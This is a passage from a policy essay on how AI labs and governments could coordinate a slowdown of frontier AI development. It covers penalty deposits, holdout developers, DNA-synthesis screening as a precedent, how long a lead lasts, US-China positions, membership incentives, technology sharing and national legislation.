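Even a measured response can go wrong if the labs disagree about the facts. Suppose each of two labs copies what the other did in the last round, and Lab A wrongly believes that Lab B raced. A races in the next round, B races in the round after, and they take turns racing from then on. With the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each lab alternates between 5 and 0, averaging 2.5 per round instead of the 3 it got before. The forgiving strategy that Barrett examined, in which the guilty party accepts one round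 of punishment, doesn't help here because B doesn't think it is guilty. The labs need someone they both trust to decide what happened.

Fixing the size of the response in advance also helps. Ostrom found that long-lived groups of farmers and fishers usually punish a first offence lightly and repeated ones more heavily. If a lab skips 20 days of a 90-day wait, for example, the agreement could let each rival shorten one wait by 20 days and then require everyone to return to 90. The offender would gain little, and the others would have no excuse to abandon the rule altogether.

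A better penalty would leave everyone's safety precautions in place. Each lab could deposit money with a bank when it signs, and lose it if an independent arbitrator finds a breach. At a 30 percent chance of detection, the deposit in the example would have to exceed $1.67 billion. If better checks raised the chance to 60 percent, about $830 million would be enough. Forfeited deposits should go to something like safety research rather than to rival labs, which would then have a reason to make false accusations.

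With a deposit, no one has to persuade thousands of customers to act, and a lab can't avoid the penalty by refusing to pay after the breach. But a court must be willing to uphold the arbitrator's decision. American labs could choose a court at home, while an agreement between American and Chinese labs would need a bank and an arbitrator in a country that both sides trusted. The antitrust risk would be greatest if labs lost the deposit for releasing models too early.

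## Dealing with developers who do not join

Deposits and other penalties work only on labs that have signed an agreement. A holdout has made no promise that it could be penalized for breaking, and it can gain from the members' restraint. If members delay their next models, a holdout can take the lead or win customers who don't want to wait. If members refuse to help someone with something dangerous, that person can ask the holdout instead.

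*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that Amodei's plan would stop American developers from competing for customers who want open-weight models. Users downloaded Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models three billion times in six months. The argument seems right about the plan's safety rules, because nobody can recall published weights, but those rules would cause the same problem even if nobody slowed down.

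### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have dealt with holdouts since 2009. A customer sends a genetic sequence and receives the DNA by post. Companies that *screen* orders compare the sequence with those of dangerous germs and check who the customer is. Concern grew in 2006, when a *Guardian* reporter had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat.

Five companies responded by founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreeing to screen orders in the same way. They said they had about 80 percent of the world's capacity, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009). EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) reports that the consortium had 23 members by 2022. Yet NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, still estimates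 the consortium's market share at 80 percent, so about one order in five probably goes unscreened.

A persistent buyer can easily get round screening if some DNA suppliers don't do it. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of reaching a company that doesn't screen, five attempts give a 67 percent chance of reaching at least one. A buyer who knows which companies don't screen needs only one attempt. Members could report the buyers they refuse, but NSCEB's *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024), from an American commission on biotechnology, found that no law required them to. The commission also noted that a sophisticated group could make the DNA without ordering it.

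Screening also puts members at a disadvantage on price. A screening cost of $3 would be 3 percent of a $100 order, but 15 percent if better technology cut the price to $20. Center for Health Security (2025) says the market favours companies that avoid this cost. Consortium members have to show when they join that they can screen, but according to EBRC they don't have to pass another test afterwards, so some could cut back on screening without leaving.

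In April 2024 the White House tried to change these incentives by requiring scientists with federal research grants to buy from companies that screen, so that holdouts would lose those customers. But in May 2025, days after the requirement was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The European Commission proposed a legal duty to screen that December. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues for a single standard for all companies, which would remove the holdouts' price advantage. Buyers can still get around a funding rule by spending private money, or a national law by ordering from abroad.

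### How long a lead lasts

Unlike a DNA company that screens orders and loses some sales, an AI lab that slows down may lose its lead. In his September essay, Amodei therefore says that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows.

Suppose the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction s of its normal speed, while the follower carries on at full speed. The gap shrinks by 1 − s months every month, so the follower catches up after

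L/(1 − s) months.

A leader that is eight months ahead and drops to half speed has 16 months before the follower catches up. At three-quarters speed it has 32. In both cases the total delay is eight months.

This assumes that the leader knows its lead and that both sides' speeds stay the same. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Caught at half speed after | Caught at three-quarters speed after |
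|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 months | 32 months |
| The lead is really four months | 8 months | 16 months |
| Copying makes the follower 25 percent faster | 11 months | 16 months |
| Someone steals the leader's best model in month six | 6 months | 6 months |
| AI doubles the follower's research speed after month six | 9 months | 11 months |
| Half the follower's progress depends on the leader's | 32 months | 64 months |
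| The leader's full speed is 1.9 times the follower's | 160 months | Never |

A wrong estimate of the lead is dangerous because the leading developer may discover the error too late. Suppose it believes it is eight months ahead and plans to work at half speed for a year, expecting to finish two months ahead of a rival working at full speed. If its lead was really four months, it will finish the year two months behind.

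Training a model on another model's answers, called *distillation*, lets a follower skip some of the work. The Decoder reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. But a follower that relies on distillation has less to copy when the leader slows down, which would make it safer for one country to slow down alone. *America First*, an August 2026 essay, considers whether the United States could slow down alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model.

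The last row comes from *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. As AI does more of the research, research speed depends more on computing power. Parrack thinks this could make the American lab about 1.9 times as fast as the Chinese one when their models are equally capable. If the American lab then slowed to half speed, it would work at 95 percent of the Chinese lab's pace.

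The result depends heavily on that estimate. If the American lab were only 1.5 times as fast, the follower would catch up in 32 months instead of 160. Parrack also accepts that theft could suddenly erase the lead and that China might pool its computing power when American labs couldn't. But the analysis does show that measuring a lead only in months understates how much a leader with many more chips can slow down without losing its lead.

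### How far behind the others are

Estimates of the current gap between open-weight and closed models differ by a factor of two for the same model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long ago a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the American model Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind. But a reply to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, points out that on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a closed model had passed K3.1 Pro's score six months before K3.1 Pro was released. A leader that slowed to half speed would be caught in about six months by Raschka's figure and about a year by the other.

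Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. It also finds that the length of task an open model can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months even if no one slowed down. This forecast is fragile because a single strong closed model could change the trend.

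All these figures compare released models, and either side may have better ones it hasn't released. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects to speaking of a single lead. The United States could have the best model at mathematics while China has AI in more factories, and it isn't obvious which would matter in a conflict.

Brookings attributes the Chinese labs' lag partly to American controls on advanced chips and partly to a shortage of capital. Anthropic argued in May that the controls had helped create the democracies' lead in computing power. It predicted a lead of 12 to 24 months in model intelligence if Washington stopped smuggling, distillation and the use of American chips through foreign data centres.

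The US government has since begun requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, under a rule that took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that if Moonshot lost all access to such data centres, it would expect the time between its major releases to double to a year or more. If that halved its rate of progress, an American lab could also slow to half speed and keep its lead over Moonshot. It is too early to tell whether this will happen. Anthropic competes with Moonshot and gains commercially from such controls.

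### When to spend the lead

Because the total delay is limited, labs have to choose when to use it. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei imagined a two-year lead and suggested spending six months of it on safety. The same share of today's lead would be about three to six weeks.

In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) prefers a global pause but proposes a backup in case nobody can negotiate one. The labs that take the danger seriously would stop together at the last possible moment and stay stopped for as long as their joint lead over the next lab lasted. They could then study AI that is almost superintelligent, and should learn more from it than they can from today's models. The obvious danger is that they misjudge when to stop.

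In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends stopping earlier. One lab would announce that it had stopped capability research, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume if nobody followed. This risks only part of the lead and might start a wider pause. Irving concedes that companies are bad at acting on ambiguous evidence. The lab would have to judge whether a rival's vague statement counted as following. By Raschka's estimate, waiting three months to find out could use up the whole lead.

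### What Chinese officials and labs say

Amodei's September plan called for cooperation with China, but also for Washington to stop selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Asked about the essay two days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI and warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). China's commerce ministry also objected (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

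These officials did not deny that AI is dangerous. Castillo and Chan also quote China's minister of state security, who had called for faster work on a system for "preventing and managing AI security risks". President Xi Jinping wants a global framework for governing AI, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. But Beijing rejects a deal under which China would slow down and stay permanently behind, and an American official would probably reject the same terms.

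Chinese labs have said less about pacing. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, and that China could not remain a follower forever. That December, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments that covered testing and transparency but not speed. Moonshot's removal of hacking data from K3.1 Pro is so far the clearest restraint by a Chinese lab. No Chinese lab appears to have offered to slow down if American labs did.

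Chinese scholars have followed the American proposals closely. In July, a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai analysed Anthropic's earlier idea of a coordinated pause and stressed the strict limits Anthropic had attached to it.

### Rewards for joining and a minimum number of members

A fairly small benefit that only members receive can attract many holdouts. In Barrett's example of five countries, only two sign because each further country gets 1 more by staying out than by joining. A members-only benefit worth more than 1 to each country would bring in all five and raise their total payoff from 22 to 55, not counting the benefit itself.

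The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, barred its members from trading those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Richer members later paid poorer members' costs of complying. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. But the chemicals had affordable substitutes, so joining was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead in AI might be.

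Few of the benefits AI labs could offer are suitable for persuading others to join. Withholding warnings about security flaws would endanger a holdout's customers. Government contracts would attract American labs but not Chinese ones. Access to advanced chips would probably attract Chinese labs most, but a lab that joined, collected the chips and then left would be a stronger rival. The supplier could reduce this risk by renting out computing power instead of handing over chips, and cutting it off after a breach.

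The protocol also had a *minimum-participation clause*, under which the protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. As with an assurance contract, early signers would not be bound if too few others joined.

If an AI agreement needed signatures from labs with 90 percent of American and Chinese computing power before it took effect, by Parrack's figures American labs could meet that minimum by themselves. The agreement would then start without the holdouts that worried its members, so it should name some Chinese labs that must sign.

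But a party whose signature is essential can demand large concessions in return. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only if countries that produced 55 percent of the rich world's 1990 emissions ratified it. After the United States refused, the protocol couldn't take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, months after the European Union backed Russia's bid to join the World Trade Organization.

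### Sharing technology with a laggard

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a trade between two rivals in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up a dangerous line of research in return. In the model, each side builds up knowledge over time, and nobody knows when a breakthrough will come. Ordinary advances bring immediate benefits, but some new technologies turn out to harm everyone. The first side to reach transformative AI wins a prize, and the other suffers a loss.

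Paying the laggard not to race would be simpler than sharing technology, but one side would have a reason to break the deal. If the leader paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and race anyway. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once it was too far ahead for the laggard to catch up. The laggard can foresee this and won't agree. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

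When being first matters a lot, the trade sometimes works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. In an example much simpler than Stafford and Trager's model, the prize is worth 100, and p is the laggard's chance of winning it. Racing also gives the laggard 5 from ordinary advances and leaves the leader 5 worse off because of the added risk. The leader can offer a fixed package of technology that is worth 35 to the laggard and leaves the leader 20 worse off.

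| Laggard's chance of winning | Laggard: race or deal | Leader: race or deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (large gap) | 10 or 35 | 90 or 80 | The leader won't share |
| 20% | 25 or 35 | 75 or 80 | Both prefer the deal |
| 40% (small gap) | 45 or 35 | 55 or 80 | The laggard won't stop |

Bargaining over the package could widen the range. But a laggard very far behind would still have little to threaten the leader with if the leader stopped sharing. Stafford and Trager also find that if ordinary advances are worth little, a distant laggard may give up, in which case no trade is needed.

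The trade doesn't require perfect monitoring. A leader might hide discoveries from its partner, but selling products based on them would reveal that it had them.

Stafford and Trager use the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their precedent. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and get help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Alliances explain part of this restraint. Critics also argue that civilian help has sometimes spread weapons technology.

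That criticism is more serious for AI. Inspectors can tell a power station from a bomb, but a better method of training a medical model may also improve one that hacks or does AI research. Labs could share finished applications or safety methods with less risk, but these might not be worth enough to persuade a rival to stop. Chip controls complicate the trade further. They extend the American lead, which gives American labs more time to slow down alone, but they may also leave China so far behind that Washington sees no reason to offer it anything.

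### Talks between states

Only governments could make most of these trades. During a state visit in September, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his November essay. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, though it doesn't limit anyone's research. It is easy to maintain because neither side gives up a lead.

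Efforts that included more countries have asked less of them. Britain brought the United States and China together at Bletchley Park in 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that recognised the risk of catastrophic harm from advanced AI but set no limits. Neither the United States nor China joined the Paris Call in 2026. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The UN could not force the United States or China to accept such a framework.

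In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that American labs should pause research immediately to show China that they are serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because, he says, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than any American lead.

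Waiting for a larger lead before negotiating is also risky. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the companies' work before their advantage became permanent.

### What a law could and could not do

Amodei's November essay turns to legislation because voluntary steps bind only the companies that take them, whereas a law would bind every company within its reach. He wants the government to be able to block both the release of a model and its training inside a company. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Parekh points out that OpenAI's essay, published the same day, didn't name an enforcer.

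A national law would give the leading lab more room to slow down. Suppose Lab A is one month ahead of Lab B, another American lab, and four months ahead of the best Chinese lab. If only A drops to half speed, B catches up in two months. If a law slows both equally, they keep their order, and the Chinese lab needs eight months to catch A. The law would also remove most of the antitrust risk.

But it would not slow the Chinese lab. A country can set conditions for foreign companies that sell there, as the EU does, and it can withhold chips. Neither would stop a foreign lab from training a model at home on chips it already has and publishing the weights.

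Lifland's modelling suggests that Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, but the first delay would be shorter than the United States' lead over China even if that lead is only 93 days, and the second would be shorter if the lead is six months. The United States could therefore probably adopt the wait without China's agreement, though it would gain only a few months.

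Parekh says Amodei intends his principles for other countries' laws as well. If China passed a similar law, the two governments could cover most of the holdouts without signing a treaty. But each government would slow its own labs with no way to make the other enforce its law.
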